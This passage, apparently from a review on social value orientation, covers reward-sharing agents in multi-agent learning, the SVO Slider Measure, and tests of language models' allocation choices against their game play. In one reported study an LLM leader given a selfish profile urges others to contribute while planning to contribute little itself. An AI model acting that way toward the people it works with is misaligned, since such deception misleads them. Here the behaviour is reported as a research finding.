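| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
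| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform 90° populations had high total rewards, but a few agents collected most of them. When every agent is trained to direct reward to others, most end up doing the work while a few specialise in eating. McKee and colleagues therefore also compared the median agent's return, which was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Clean Up.

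In one mixed population per game, each with an average target of 75°, agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents. In Clean Up, they also removed more pollution and went to the river while apples were still in view, instead of waiting for the orchard to empty.

### Diversity or a higher average

The comparison of medians doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because only the uniform group includes the extreme targets of 0° and 90°. The two kinds of population share only one average, 45°. At that average, the mixed populations collected 764 in HarvestPatch and the uniform ones 666, a small gap given the mixed totals' standard deviation of 236. In Clean Up, both collected almost nothing.

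The most impressive result from a mixed population is the 1,939 in Clean Up at 75°, but McKee and colleagues trained no uniform 75° population to compare it with. A 75° target lets an agent keep some reward for itself, which may be enough to stop most agents from refusing to eat. Among the mixed populations, the median return was highest when the average target was high. A wider spread of targets helped slightly in HarvestPatch if the average was high, and had no significant effect in Clean Up. The average target therefore probably explains most of the gains, although the spreads were too narrow to rule out a benefit from much greater diversity.

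In theory, diversity in α could help or hurt. Suppose agents contribute to a public good only if α is at least 0.4. If everyone has α = 0.3, nobody contributes, but if half have 0.1 and half have 0.5, the average is the same and half contribute. If everyone has α = 0.5, everyone contributes, but if half have 0.2 and half have 0.8, only half do. In this example, diversity helps when the average is below the threshold and hurts when it is above. The effect is less clear in a game like Clean Up, where half the group may be enough to do the cleaning.

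### Training against varied partners

In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) tested whether a varied population makes good training partners. They used the linear SVO formula instead of a penalty, and trained four agents together with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. In a two-player game, these angles correspond to α of about −0.27, 0, 1.73 and 3.73. They then froze these agents' policies and trained a newcomer to maximize its own reward against them. They trained another newcomer against agents that were all selfish.

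In three of the games, two players walk around collecting cooperative and defecting tokens, and their payoffs depend on the mix each holds when they interact. The fourth game was Externality Mushrooms, for which the varied population had five agents. Madhushani and colleagues tested the newcomers with unfamiliar partners, including unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and, in the two-player games, several versions of tit-for-tat. For each test, they scored the best agent 1 and the worst 0.

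| Game | Newcomer trained with varied partners | Newcomer trained with selfish partners | Ordinary selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Training with varied partners changed how the newcomer behaved. In the stag hunt, it learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In chicken, it learned to defect against cooperators and give way to defectors. So a selfish agent trained among altruists can become more responsive to its partners without becoming kinder. The effect on its score was small in the stag hunt, based on only three training runs, and negative in chicken.

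In the prisoner's dilemma, the newcomer always defected. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which give the same thresholds as Game B, 1/4 and 2/3. Two of the four partners had weights below both thresholds and always defected, while the other two had weights above both and always cooperated. Defecting was the newcomer's best reply to all four. Adding a partner with a weight between the thresholds wouldn't have made the newcomer cooperate, because a selfish agent has a reason to cooperate only if it meets reciprocators, and in a single round a partner with such a weight defects against cooperators.

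### Letting the weights change

A designer who doesn't know what weights to choose can let them change during training. How they change depends largely on whose payoff drives the updates.

One method is to evolve the weights between generations while the agents learn their policies within each lifetime. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) as an example. There, an evolutionary algorithm tunes a small neural network that combines the agents' past and expected rewards. If agents reproduce according to their own material payoffs, unconditional altruists tend to die out. The outcome changes if each agent's score is half of its pair's total. In Game A, an agent with α = 0.7 then scores 8 with a partner of its own kind and 5 with a selfish one, while a selfish agent scores 5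 with an altruist and 4 with another selfish agent. Altruists score higher with either partner, so their share of the population grows.

Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, let agents adjust the weights while they are learning to play. The agents minimise losses. Each starts by keeping 99% of its own loss and can pass more of it to the others, which leaves the group's total loss unchanged. The goal is to reduce the price of anarchy, but that is too hard to compute during training, so each agent uses an upper bound that covers only the next small learning step:

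1 + Δt × max(0, d(log f)/dt + |∇f|²/(μf))

Here f is the agent's loss after sharing, Δt is the step size, ∇f is the gradient of the loss with respect to the agent's own strategy, and μ is a constant the designer chooses. If this agent were the only one learning, its loss would fall at a rate of |∇f|², and with μ = 1 the two terms inside the brackets would cancel. The bound therefore rises above 1 when the other agents' learning is making this one worse off. The agent changes its shares only when its loss isn't falling fast enough. When agents can't calculate these gradients, each tries a small random change to its shares for a while and moves the opposite way if its return drops.

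Each agent updates its weights based on its own loss after sharing, yet the agents often become less selfish. In one run of a prisoner's dilemma, two agents went from minimising their own losses to minimising the average of both losses, which corresponds to α = 1. In a road network where a new shortcut lengthens everyone's trip from 65 to 80 minutes, four drivers using the method got close to the best possible average trip time.

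The weights were less stable in Coins, where an agent gets 1 for picking up any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin was theirs. An agent needs α of at least 0.5 to leave the other's coins alone. Gemp and colleagues' agents learned to do this, then swung back towards selfishness and took each other's coins for a while before cooperating again. Similar swings occurred under various training settings. In five-player Clean Up, the agents took turns cleaning and all earned something, whereas agents trained to maximise the group's total always left two of the five to do all the cleaning.

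Li and colleagues prefer fixed roles. Each agent learns what share of its reward to give to every agent. It adjusts these shares to increase its own material reward, accounting for how the recipients will change their behaviour in response. The designer sets the number of roles by limiting how many independent patterns the table of shares can contain. Each agent's policy depends on the pattern of shares it receives.

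In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents shared rewards until they were both cooperating and then almost stopped. Their weights ended up near zero, so by the definition based on altruism weights they are selfish, even though they cooperate. Selfish agents can keep cooperating when the game is repeated. Cooperation is harder to explain in a three-player Escape Room, where two agents pull levers so that the third can leave. Sharing faded there too, but pulling a lever lowers an agent's payoff by 1, so without sharing a selfish agent would rather stay where it is, and the roles aren't an equilibrium. They probably lasted because the agents had stopped exploring.

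In two-player Clean Up, the agent that ate the apples kept giving reward to the one that cleaned. With ten players, Li and colleagues' agents earned about twice as much as agents using a rival method in which they learn to reward each other. That result depends on how many roles the designer chooses. Two to four worked well, while one or nine did much worse. Li and colleagues also tried D3C in two-player Clean Up and found that its agents hardly cleaned, so its success with five players may not carry over to other versions of the game.

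### New weights in every episode

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) assigns weights at random instead of searching for good ones. At the start of each training episode, a program splits the agents into random groups and gives each agent a random mixture of its group's rewards to maximise. The agents see only a noisy version of these mixtures, with a different amount of noise for each agent. An agent that can't tell whether another agent cares about it has to judge by that agent's behaviour.

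Because the weights are an input to the policy, Baker could set them all to zero after training and have the agents play the original game. One test was a repeated donation game in which helping lowers the helper's payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 4. Ordinary selfish learners ended up defecting. Agents trained with random weights cooperated with copies of themselves, and defected more often against an unconditional defector than against an unconditional cooperator. Uncertainty mattered, since reciprocity never emerged when agents in a group shared rewards equally and knew exactly who was in it.

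In a three-player version, agents also responded to how they had seen others treat someone else. This behavior was less reliable, and in the harder of two tests it appeared only when agents had often trained against earlier versions of each other.

The agents could also form teams. In a game with five agents, two agents who choose each other get 2 each, while an agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2. Selfish learners earned nothing on average, but agents trained with random weights formed pairs that usually lasted the whole episode. In a physical simulation with enough food for two of three agents, two often joined forces against the third. The average reward was higher than among selfish agents, but the third agent in some cases suffered up to 90% of the deaths.

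Baker's weights can't drift towards selfishness because the program draws new ones each time. Agents still reciprocate when their weights are zero, so an agent's training weight is a poor guide to how it will treat a partner later.

### Language models with assigned profiles

Researchers can also give language models a social value orientation by describing it in the prompt. The prompt doesn't make a model maximise a formula set by the angle, so they have to check how the instruction affects its choices.

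In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the profiles of people who had played a centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn for six turns, and whoever ends the game takes 75% of it. A player who expects the other to end the game next turn should pass on the first turn if their weight α on the other's payoff is at least 0.2, but on the fifth only if α is at least 0.69. Players with different weights should therefore stop at different points.

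The models did respond in roughly this way. More prosocial profiles made them less likely to end the game at every turn but one. The exception was the last turn of a version where passing at that point left both players with nothing. Using the human profiles reduced the average gap between the models' choices and people's by 25% in that version and 36% in one that ended with an equal split. Even so, in the first version, ending the game at random half the time matched people better than all but two of the models.

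A simulation that mixes different models may also mix the weights agents put on others' payoffs, even if nobody assigns profiles. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) finds that some models start out selfish and become more prosocial as norms form, while others try to maximise everyone's total payoff from the beginning.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had five copies of one model play a game in which they ran a settlement on Mars, with angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°. Each player divided its time between maintaining the settlement and earning points, and everyone's points fell to zero if the settlement failed. The settlement survived in 81% of games. The 60° player spent more than twice as much time on maintenance as the −15° player and averaged 4 points, while the −15°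 player averaged 10. Groups that included lower angles, down to −30°, did worse on maintenance and equality, and often on points, so more diversity did not help when it meant including more competitive players.

The settlement survived more often when the leader had a low angle. In two examples, the −15° leader urged the others to put the settlement first while planning to contribute very little itself. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that a selfish leader has more to gain by persuading others to contribute, whereas a prosocial one already contributes nearly as much as it can.

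Leaders' profiles had a different effect in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026). Agents harvest a shared stock that regrows after each of six rounds. In some groups, one leader with an assigned profile sets the policy throughout. In others, agents without profiles vote each round among four candidates with profiles. The table gives the total harvest when the researchers told agents to be truthful.

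| Leadership | 8 agents, GPT-4o | 20 agents, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 100 |
| Fixed competitive leader | 101 | 105 |
| Fixed individualistic leader | 165 | 111 |
| Fixed prosocial leader | 221 | 173 |
| Fixed altruistic leader | 182 | 137 |
| Elected, one candidate of each type | 179 | 160 |
| Elected, candidates lean altruistic | 186 | 117 |
| Elected, candidates lean competitive | 171 | 207 |

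Across all their experiments, Faulkner and colleagues found that groups with elections harvested 55% more than groups without leaders and 17% more than groups with fixed leaders. But the fixed-leader average behind the 17% figure includes competitive leaders, who nearly always exhausted the stock. With eight agents, groups with a fixed prosocial leader did better than any of the elected groups. A mixed set of candidates is therefore most useful when nobody knows their profiles in advance, because voters can replace a bad leader, and voters in these experiments usually preferred prosocial or altruistic ones.

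With 20 agents, the groups with the most selfish candidates harvested the most. The stock lasted all six rounds in every one of their runs, as it did under a fixed prosocial leader, so the difference came from how much the agents took. Altruistic leaders in the other groups took less than one unit per round, and some of what they left went to waste because the stock could not grow beyond its maximum size.

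## Measuring the weight with allocation choices

Nobody has written down the altruism weight of a person or of a language model trained on human text. One way to measure it is to offer a series of choices about how to divide points with someone who has no say. Because the other person can't respond, the chooser doesn't have to guess what they will do. Having to guess makes a defection in Game A hard to interpret. The human profiles that Saponara and colleagues gave to language models came from a test of this kind, the SVO Slider Measure.

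### Six lines and an angle

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, built the test from four splits, each suited to a different motive. An altruist would like 50 points for themselves and 100 for the other person, a prosocial person 85 each, an individualist 100 and 50, and a competitor 85 and 15. Each of the six items is a straight line between two of these splits, and the person picks a point on it, usually from nine evenly spaced options. The last column below gives one possible set of answers.

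| Item | One end (self, other) | Other end (self, other) | Example answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 63, 68 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 81, 69 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 91, 72 |

To score the answers, average the points the person kept and the points they gave, subtract 50 from each average, and take

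angle = arctan[(mean for other − 50)/(mean for self − 50)]

In the example, the averages are 84.17 for self and 71.5 for the other person. Subtracting 50 from each leaves 34.17 and 21.5. Dividing 21.5 by 34.17 gives 0.63, so the angle is arctan(0.63) = 32.2°.

Murphy and colleagues label people altruistic above 57.15°, prosocial between 22.45° and 57.15°, individualistic between −12.04° and 22.45°, and competitive below that. They calculated how someone with each pure motive would score, then set the boundaries halfway between neighbouring motives. For example, a pure altruist scores 61.39° and someone who maximises the total payoff scores at most 52.91°, which puts the boundary at 57.15°. They recommend using the angle itself where possible, because information is lost when people are grouped under labels.

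Researchers can also use the answers to detect careless responding. Every pair of the four splits shares a line, so the end a person leans towards on each item shows which of the two splits they prefer. The person in the example ranks the prosocial split first, then the individualistic, altruistic and competitive ones, which was the most common ranking in Murphy and colleagues' sample. Someone who prefers one split to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first was probably guessing.

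### The older tests

The *triple-dominance measure* has nine items with three options each. One item offers 500 points each, 560 for oneself and 300 for the other, or 490 for oneself and 90 for the other. A person who makes at least six choices of the same type is classified as that type. In this item, an agent with a constant α gives up 60 points to give the other 200 more if α is above 0.3, and picks the competitive option (490 and 90) if α is below −1/3. The test therefore places an agent's α in one of three wide ranges.

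The *ring measure* consists of 24 choices, each between two splits. In the standard version, the two splits are neighbouring points on a circle. Adding up the chosen splits gives an angle.

Murphy and colleagues gave all three tests to 56 people over three weekly sessions and paid some of them according to a randomly chosen answer. The slider put 89% of people in the same category twice, compared with 70% for triple dominance and 68% for the ring. The correlation between people's angles in the two sessions was 0.92 for the slider and 0.60 for the ring. The ring was at a slight disadvantage because its two sessions were two weeks apart instead of one. But *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, an independent study with a longer interval, also found the slider the most reliable of the three.

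That study also found a weakness in the slider, which sorts random answers into categories unevenly. Someone who marks the middle of every line scores 22.6°, almost exactly on the boundary between individualists and prosocials. Random answers scatter around this value, so they rarely look altruistic or competitive and can easily be mistaken for moderate concern.

### Whether the angle estimates α

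If a person could choose any split on a circle centred on 50 points each, the angle of their choice would give α directly, because someone who maximises their own points plus α times the other's would pick the split whose angle has a tangent of α. But the slider offers splits along straight lines, where such a person always chooses one end.

In item 4, moving from 85 and 15 to 50 and 100 reduces the chooser's payoff by 35 points and raises the other person's by 85, so it is worthwhile if α is above 35/85, or 0.41. An agent with α = 0.35 values 85 and 15 at 90.25, the middle split of 68 and 58 at 88.3, and 50 and 100 at 85, so it chooses 85 and 15. An agent with α = 0.05 makes the same choice, even though it puts a seventh as much weight on the other person's payoff.

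Each of the other lines has its own switching point, and together they allow only a few scores.

| True α | Slider angle | Tangent of the angle |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.43 | −16.3° | −0.29 |
| −0.43 to 0 | −7.8° | −0.14 |
| 0 to 0.41 | 7.8° | 0.14 |
| 0.43 to 1 | 37.1° | 0.76 |
| 1 to 2.33 | 52.9° | 1.32 |
| Above 2.33 | 61.4° | 1.83 |

(Between 0.41 and 0.43 the angle is 28.6°. The limits are approximate, because the nine splits are rounded to whole points.)

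The thresholds for Games A and B, 1/4 and 2/3, both fall in the middle of a row. An agent with α = 0.2 and one with α = 0.35 get the same score, although only the second would cooperate with a cooperator in Game A. The most common score in Murphy and colleagues' sample, 7.8°, is compatible with any weight from 0 to 0.41. The ring is less reliable for people but more precise for a machine with a constant weight. If its 24 points are evenly spaced, the angle it gives is always within 7.5° of the true one.

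The slider's category boundaries also depend on where its lines lie, so they don't apply to other uses of the angle. Faulkner and colleagues told language models that the angle represents how much a leader values others' outcomes relative to its own, and assigned altruistic leaders angles between 57.15° and 90°. A leader with a true angle of 60° would have an α of 1.73, but it would score 52.9° on the slider and count as prosocial rather than altruistic.

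People often choose splits between the two ends, as in the example. A constant weight can explain this only if the person is indifferent between all the splits on the line. Otherwise, the angle summarises a more complicated preference.

### Caring about the total or about equality

One such preference is for equal outcomes. Someone who always picks the split with the smallest gap scores 37.5° on the six items, almost the same as an altruist with a constant α between 0.43 and 1. To tell these motives apart, Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items, whose lines all pass through an equal split.

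One item runs from 50 for oneself and 100 for the other person to 100 for oneself and 90 for the other. A person who wants the highest total picks 100 and 90, which add up to 190. A person who wants equality picks about 92 each, which lowers the total by about 7 points. On each item, the researchers measure how far the answer is from the most equal split and how far it is from the highest total. They average each distance across the items, then divide the average distance from equality by the sum of the two averages. A score of 0 means that the person cares only about equality, and 1 means that they care only about the total.

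Among 79 people who consistently made prosocial choices, 29% showed a pure concern for the total, which was the most common result. Murphy and colleagues put 54% closer to equality and 45% closer to the total, but they also report a median of 0.57, which would put most people closer to the total. The safest reading is that the group was roughly evenly divided. Either way, an altruism weight poorly describes about half of the people with a prosocial angle.

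The extra items can also narrow down α for an agent with a constant weight. One line runs from 100 points for the agent and 50 for the other party to 70 for the agent and 100 for the other party, so the agent gives up 30 points to provide 50 if α is above 0.6. This separates α = 0.5 from α = 0.9, which the first six items can't do. A researcher can also write an item to test a specific threshold. For example, if the agent must choose between a split of 100 and 50 and a split of 90 and 65, its choice shows whether α is above 2/3.

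### How stable the score is in people

de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, gave the slider to 495 members of a representative Dutch panel once a month for six months. The correlation between any two months was between 0.66 and 0.84. In people who answered every month, more than half of the changes from one month to the next were under 1°, and 93% were under 13.6°.

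These figures exclude about 14% of responses as inconsistent. Some had circular preferences. In others, the person's average split was less than 35 points from the centre of the circle, which is 50 points for each person. The researchers used this cutoff because answers that favour different splits cancel out and bring the average closer to the centre. Someone who marks the middle of every line gets a distance of 32.5, which is also below the cutoff.

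Earlier studies, which de Matos Fernandes and colleagues summarise, mostly found correlations between 0.60 and 0.92 over periods from an hour to three months. The exception is a study by Reyna and colleagues, in which the correlation over one week was 0.75 for people who answered hypothetically and 0.35 for those whose answers affected their pay. The low figure may be due to chance, since the paid group had 62 people and Murphy and colleagues found high reliability with payment. But the Dutch panel's choices were hypothetical, so its results don't show whether payment lowers the correlation.

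### How well it predicts cooperation

*Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) combined 82 studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between SVO and cooperation. If half of a group were prosocial and half of its choices were cooperative, 65% of the prosocial people and 35% of the others would have cooperated. The correlation was 0.39 in studies that didn't pay participants and 0.23 in those that did. Some people may be generous in both the SVO measure and the dilemma when the payoffs are hypothetical, but less so when generosity costs them money.

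*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) compared 51 personality traits across 770 studies. SVO had the highest correlation with prosocial behaviour, at 0.26 overall. The table shows the correlation for each type of decision. In the trust game, one player sends money, the experimenter increases the amount, and the other player decides how much to return.

| Decision | Correlation with SVO |
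|---|---|
| Returning money in the trust game | 0.40 |
| Dividing money with someone who has no say | 0.32 |
| Cooperating in a social dilemma | 0.28 |
| Sending money in the trust game | 0.27 |
| Making an offer in the ultimatum game | 0.24 |
| Responding to an offer in the ultimatum game | −0.03 |

The last row is what one would expect from an altruism weight, because selfish and altruistic responders should both accept any positive offer. Thielmann and colleagues warn that SVO's lead over other traits probably comes partly from how researchers measure it. Dividing points in a questionnaire is very similar to dividing money in an experiment, whereas most other traits are measured with questions about a person's character.

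Expectations account for part of the link between social value orientation and cooperation. Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found a correlation of 0.32 between the two across 39 samples. Prosocial people also expected more cooperation from others, and these expectations explained about two fifths of the correlation. That fits the analysis of Game A, where a player with α = 0.5 cooperates only if it trusts the other player enough.

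Pletzer and colleagues found that individualists and competitors cooperated more when they expected their partner to cooperate, and the relationship was nearly as strong as among prosocial people. Someone with a fixed weight near zero would defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma whatever they expected. Individualists and competitors seem instead to use a weight that depends on the partner, though people may also adjust their stated expectations to justify what they did.

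### Giving the test to language models

Saponara and colleagues gave the six items to eight language models, four from OpenAI's GPT family and four with open weights. The models answered without reasoning first. For each item, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each of the nine splits and used these to calculate a distribution of angles. They used two prompts, one telling the model that it was a participant and should pick what it preferred, and the other telling it to predict what a participant would pick. They also listed the nine splits in the usual order and in reverse.

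Angles were higher on average when models predicted someone else's choice than when they made their own. GPT-5.4's score changed from self-interested to prosocial. The difference is weak evidence against a stable disposition, because a selfish person could correctly predict that others are generous.

The effect of order is more damaging because the options were the same. Reversing the lists lowered the average angle. Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 Nano became less prosocial, while GPT-5.4 became more prosocial.

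An agent that prefers a position in the list can get a believable score without any concern for others. With the splits in the order used in Saponara and colleagues' prompts, an agent that always picked the first option would score 30.5° and count as prosocial. With every list reversed, it would score 14.7° and count as an individualist. All the models' average angles fell between 8° and 37°, two of the most common human scores, but agents that choose by position or at random also score in that range. The distance check would catch an agent that always chose by position, since its distance is about 33 in either order, but it might miss an agent that only sometimes did so.

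The same models played more like people when Saponara and colleagues assigned them a disposition, as the previous section described. The researchers took 56 profiles from people who had played two versions of the centipede game. Each prompt listed one person's six answers, angle and label. The average gap between the models' and people's probabilities of ending the game fell from 0.32 to 0.24 in one version and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the other.

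These results are compatible because a model can use a profile without having the preferences it describes. The model only has to work out what a person with those preferences would do, which it can learn from text about people. Saponara and colleagues draw the same conclusion and suggest that SVO is useful for simulating people whether or not models have stable social preferences.

They also found no relationship between a model's own angle and how it played without a profile. With only eight models, a correlation would have to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and the correlation in people is around 0.3, so this test could easily have missed a real link. Play differed a great deal between models, but each model's play changed little with the prompt or the version of the game. For example, GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with an equal split at the end, while GPT-5.4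 ended the game from the third turn on. Models can therefore have stable habits in a game that their slider scores don't capture.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, provide stronger evidence that models' answers can differ from their play. They gave three models, including Gemma 4 31B, 15 sets of allocation choices, some of them based on the slider. In these choices, the models weighted the other person's payoff about as much as their own (α ≈ 1). But the weights that best explained their play in three social dilemmas were close to zero.

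Abels and colleagues then used the allocation answers to predict what the models would do in the last round of each game, when there was no future to plan for. The prompts also told the models how their partner would behave. Even so, every model earned more for itself in every game than its answers predicted. The answers suggested equal concern for both players, but the models' play was much closer to selfish.

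For people, a slider score is a reasonable measure of a disposition, since it stays fairly stable for months and predicts behaviour modestly well in other settings. There is not yet enough evidence to interpret a language model's score this way, so for now it is better to treat it as a description of how the model answers one kind of question under one prompt.

### A protocol for testing a model

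A researcher can still learn something from allocation choices by checking how much the choices depend on things that shouldn't matter, and then whether the choices predict anything.

1. **Order.** Shuffle the items and present every list of splits both forwards and backwards, each time in a new conversation. Record the chosen splits as well as the angle, and check them for circular preferences and short distances.
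2. **Wording.** Use several neutral versions of the instructions, along with the system prompt the model will have in use. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, asked eight older models to divide money with a participant, using ten versions of the request. Most models usually split it equally, but the long system prompts from DeepSeek's and Grok's chatbots made several of them noticeably more generous.
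3. **Stakes.** Multiply all the payoffs by the same number and change the units. Neither should affect an agent with a constant α. In Einwiller and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away a larger share of larger sums, and was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Claude 3 Haiku and a DeepSeek model hardly moved from an equal split.
4. **Recipient.** The slider's recipient is an anonymous person. A model may put different weights on its user, a stranger, a copy of itself and another company's agent, so each needs a separate score.
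5. **Play.** Turn the score into predictions before running any games, and tell the model what its partner will do so that trust doesn't affect the result. In Game A, an agent with α = 0.5 should cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. An agent that cares about equality would do the same, so Game B is needed as well. There the altruist should do the reverse, while the agent that cares about equality should still match its partner.

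If the answers change with order or wording, the researcher should report the whole range instead of an average, because averaging over a position bias gives a moderate score that describes none of the model's choices. If the answers are stable but the score poorly predicts how the model treats a partner, the researcher has to estimate the weight from the model's play instead.

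## Inferring the weight from observed play

An evaluator who can't rely on a player's answers to allocation questions has to infer its altruism weight from its choices in games. But many weights fit the same choices, and so do motives unrelated to the other player's payoff.

### What one choice reveals

Suppose Ann cooperates in a single round of Game A, thinking that Bob will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating costs her 2 if he cooperates and 4 if he defects. It gives him 8 more if he cooperates and 6 more if he defects. If she maximises her expected effective payoff, then

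α ≥ [2q + 4(1 − q)]/[8q + 6(1 − q)]

This lower limit is 1/4 if she is sure that Bob will cooperate, 3/7 (about 0.43) if she thinks he is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and 2/3 if she is sure that he will defect. An observer who doesn't know q can conclude only that α is at least 1/4. If Ann defects, the inequality reverses, and the observer can conclude only that α is at most 2/3.

In Game B, the limit rises with q, from 1/4 to 2/3, and is also 3/7 at q = 1/2. So if Ann has the same expectation in both games, whatever it is, α is at least 3/7 if she cooperates in both and at most 3/7 if she defects in both. But she may well expect Bob to behave differently in the two games, since his incentives differ.

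### Other reasons to cooperate

Even an observer who knows that Ann expected Bob to cooperate can't be sure that she cares about his payoff, because each of these explanations fits her cooperation in Game A equally well.

| Explanation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Altruism | α of at least 1/4 |
| Dislike of being ahead | g of at least 0.2 |
| Kantian morality | κ of at least 1/3 |
| Selfishness, if she expects to meet Bob again and he uses grim trigger | A discount factor of at least 1/3 |
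| Error | Any α |

Observing Ann many times doesn't necessarily rule out error. A common model sets her log odds of cooperating to k times the difference in effective payoff between cooperating and defecting. The *precision* k is high if she rarely makes mistakes. Against a partner she knows will cooperate, the difference is 8α − 2. If she cooperates in 30% of such rounds, she could be selfish with k = 0.42, or have α = 0.2 with k = 2.1. Every α below 1/4 fits that rate for some value of k.

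A second set of rounds, against a partner she knows will defect, separates the two cases. The value to her of cooperating minus that of defecting is then 6α − 4, which is negative in both. The selfish but erratic player would still cooperate 16% of the time, while the more careful altruist would cooperate only 0.3% of the time.

Outside the laboratory, the observer may not know the payoffs either. An agent that leaves an apple for someone else may be generous or may not like apples.

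### Experiments that separate the motives

In the trust game, a person might send money because they care about the recipient or because they expect to get some back. James Cox's 2004 experiment added two comparison games. In one, the recipient couldn't return anything, so an expected return couldn't explain why people sent money. In the other, recipients started with the amounts they would have had after a transfer in the trust game, but nobody had sent them anything, so whatever they gave away couldn't be repayment for a kindness.

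People sent more when the recipient could return money, and recipients gave back more when another person had sent them the money. Cox attributed these differences to trust and reciprocity, and the giving that remained in the comparison games to concern for how the money was divided. If each dollar sent becomes three, and a constant weight α explains why a person sends money with no chance of a return, then α must be at least 1/3. In the trust game, a selfish person would send money if they expected more than a dollar back for each dollar sent. Cox compared group averages, so the results don't give a weight for each person.

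Another control is to replace the partners with computers, which have no welfare to care about. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West did this in public goods games in 2016. People fell into the same types as in games with humans, including "conditional cooperators" who matched what others contributed, and their behaviour in the two settings was correlated. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income contributed more. Some participants may have matched others out of habit rather than misunderstanding, but a habit that people also apply to computers is poor evidence that they care about a partner's payoff. A contribution to human partners is evidence of altruism only to the extent that it exceeds what the same person contributes to computers.

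An experimenter can also ask Ann what she expects Bob to do, which supplies the missing q if her answer is reliable. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) removes the need for q by giving the other person no move. Participants choose between two splits, which reveals their own preferences. In some pairings they take turns choosing and predicting the other's choices, and the predictions show what they believe about the other's preferences.

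How well an observer can infer the weight depends on the game's payoffs as much as its rules. When someone divides a fixed sum, each dollar given lowers their own payoff by 1, raises the recipient's by 1 and, up to an equal split, narrows the gap by 2. These quantities always change together, so an observer can't tell from the gift which one the giver cares about. Stanley and colleagues therefore drew all four payoffs at random from 1 to 5 and compared 526 possible utility functions. They point out that if a function has no separate term for altruism, any concern for the other person is counted as dislike of inequality when the function is fitted.

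Under the selected function, most people put a positive weight on a stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as much. That would give an α of about 0.11 if the function had no other terms, but it also has separate terms for being ahead and being behind. People minded being ahead more than being behind, while those predicting a stranger's choices initially expected the opposite. Observers can therefore start with a mistaken idea of what motivates people in general, besides any mistake about a particular person.

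An experimenter can separate altruism from Kantian morality by changing a payoff that matters only to a Kantian. Suppose Ann knows that Bob will cooperate in Game A, and the experimenter lowers the mutual-defection payoff from 4 to 2. An altruist has no reason to respond, because Bob's cooperation rules out mutual defection. A Kantian still considers what would happen if both defected, so the κ needed to cooperate falls from 1/3 to 1/4. If Ann starts to cooperate after the change, concern for Bob's payoff can't be the reason.

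Researchers can also estimate both motives at once. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) reports that a 2024 study by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger did this, and that a model with both motives explained behaviour better than a model with either alone. The 2025 paper uses the same combination to analyse the ultimatum game. It finds that a person refuses positive offers only if they dislike being behind. When this dislike is weak, stronger Kantian morality raises the smallest offer they will accept. The same refusal can therefore come from a strong dislike of being behind, or from a weak dislike combined with strong morality.

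How people divide money when the recipient can't refuse helps to distinguish these cases. Using van Leeuwen and Alger's data, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe predict that two types of people would refuse low offers. When the recipient can't refuse, one type gives nothing and the other gives a substantial share. The two types have similar degrees of morality but different social preferences, so an observer who saw only the refusals would treat them as the same.

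### When the agent's tastes are unknown

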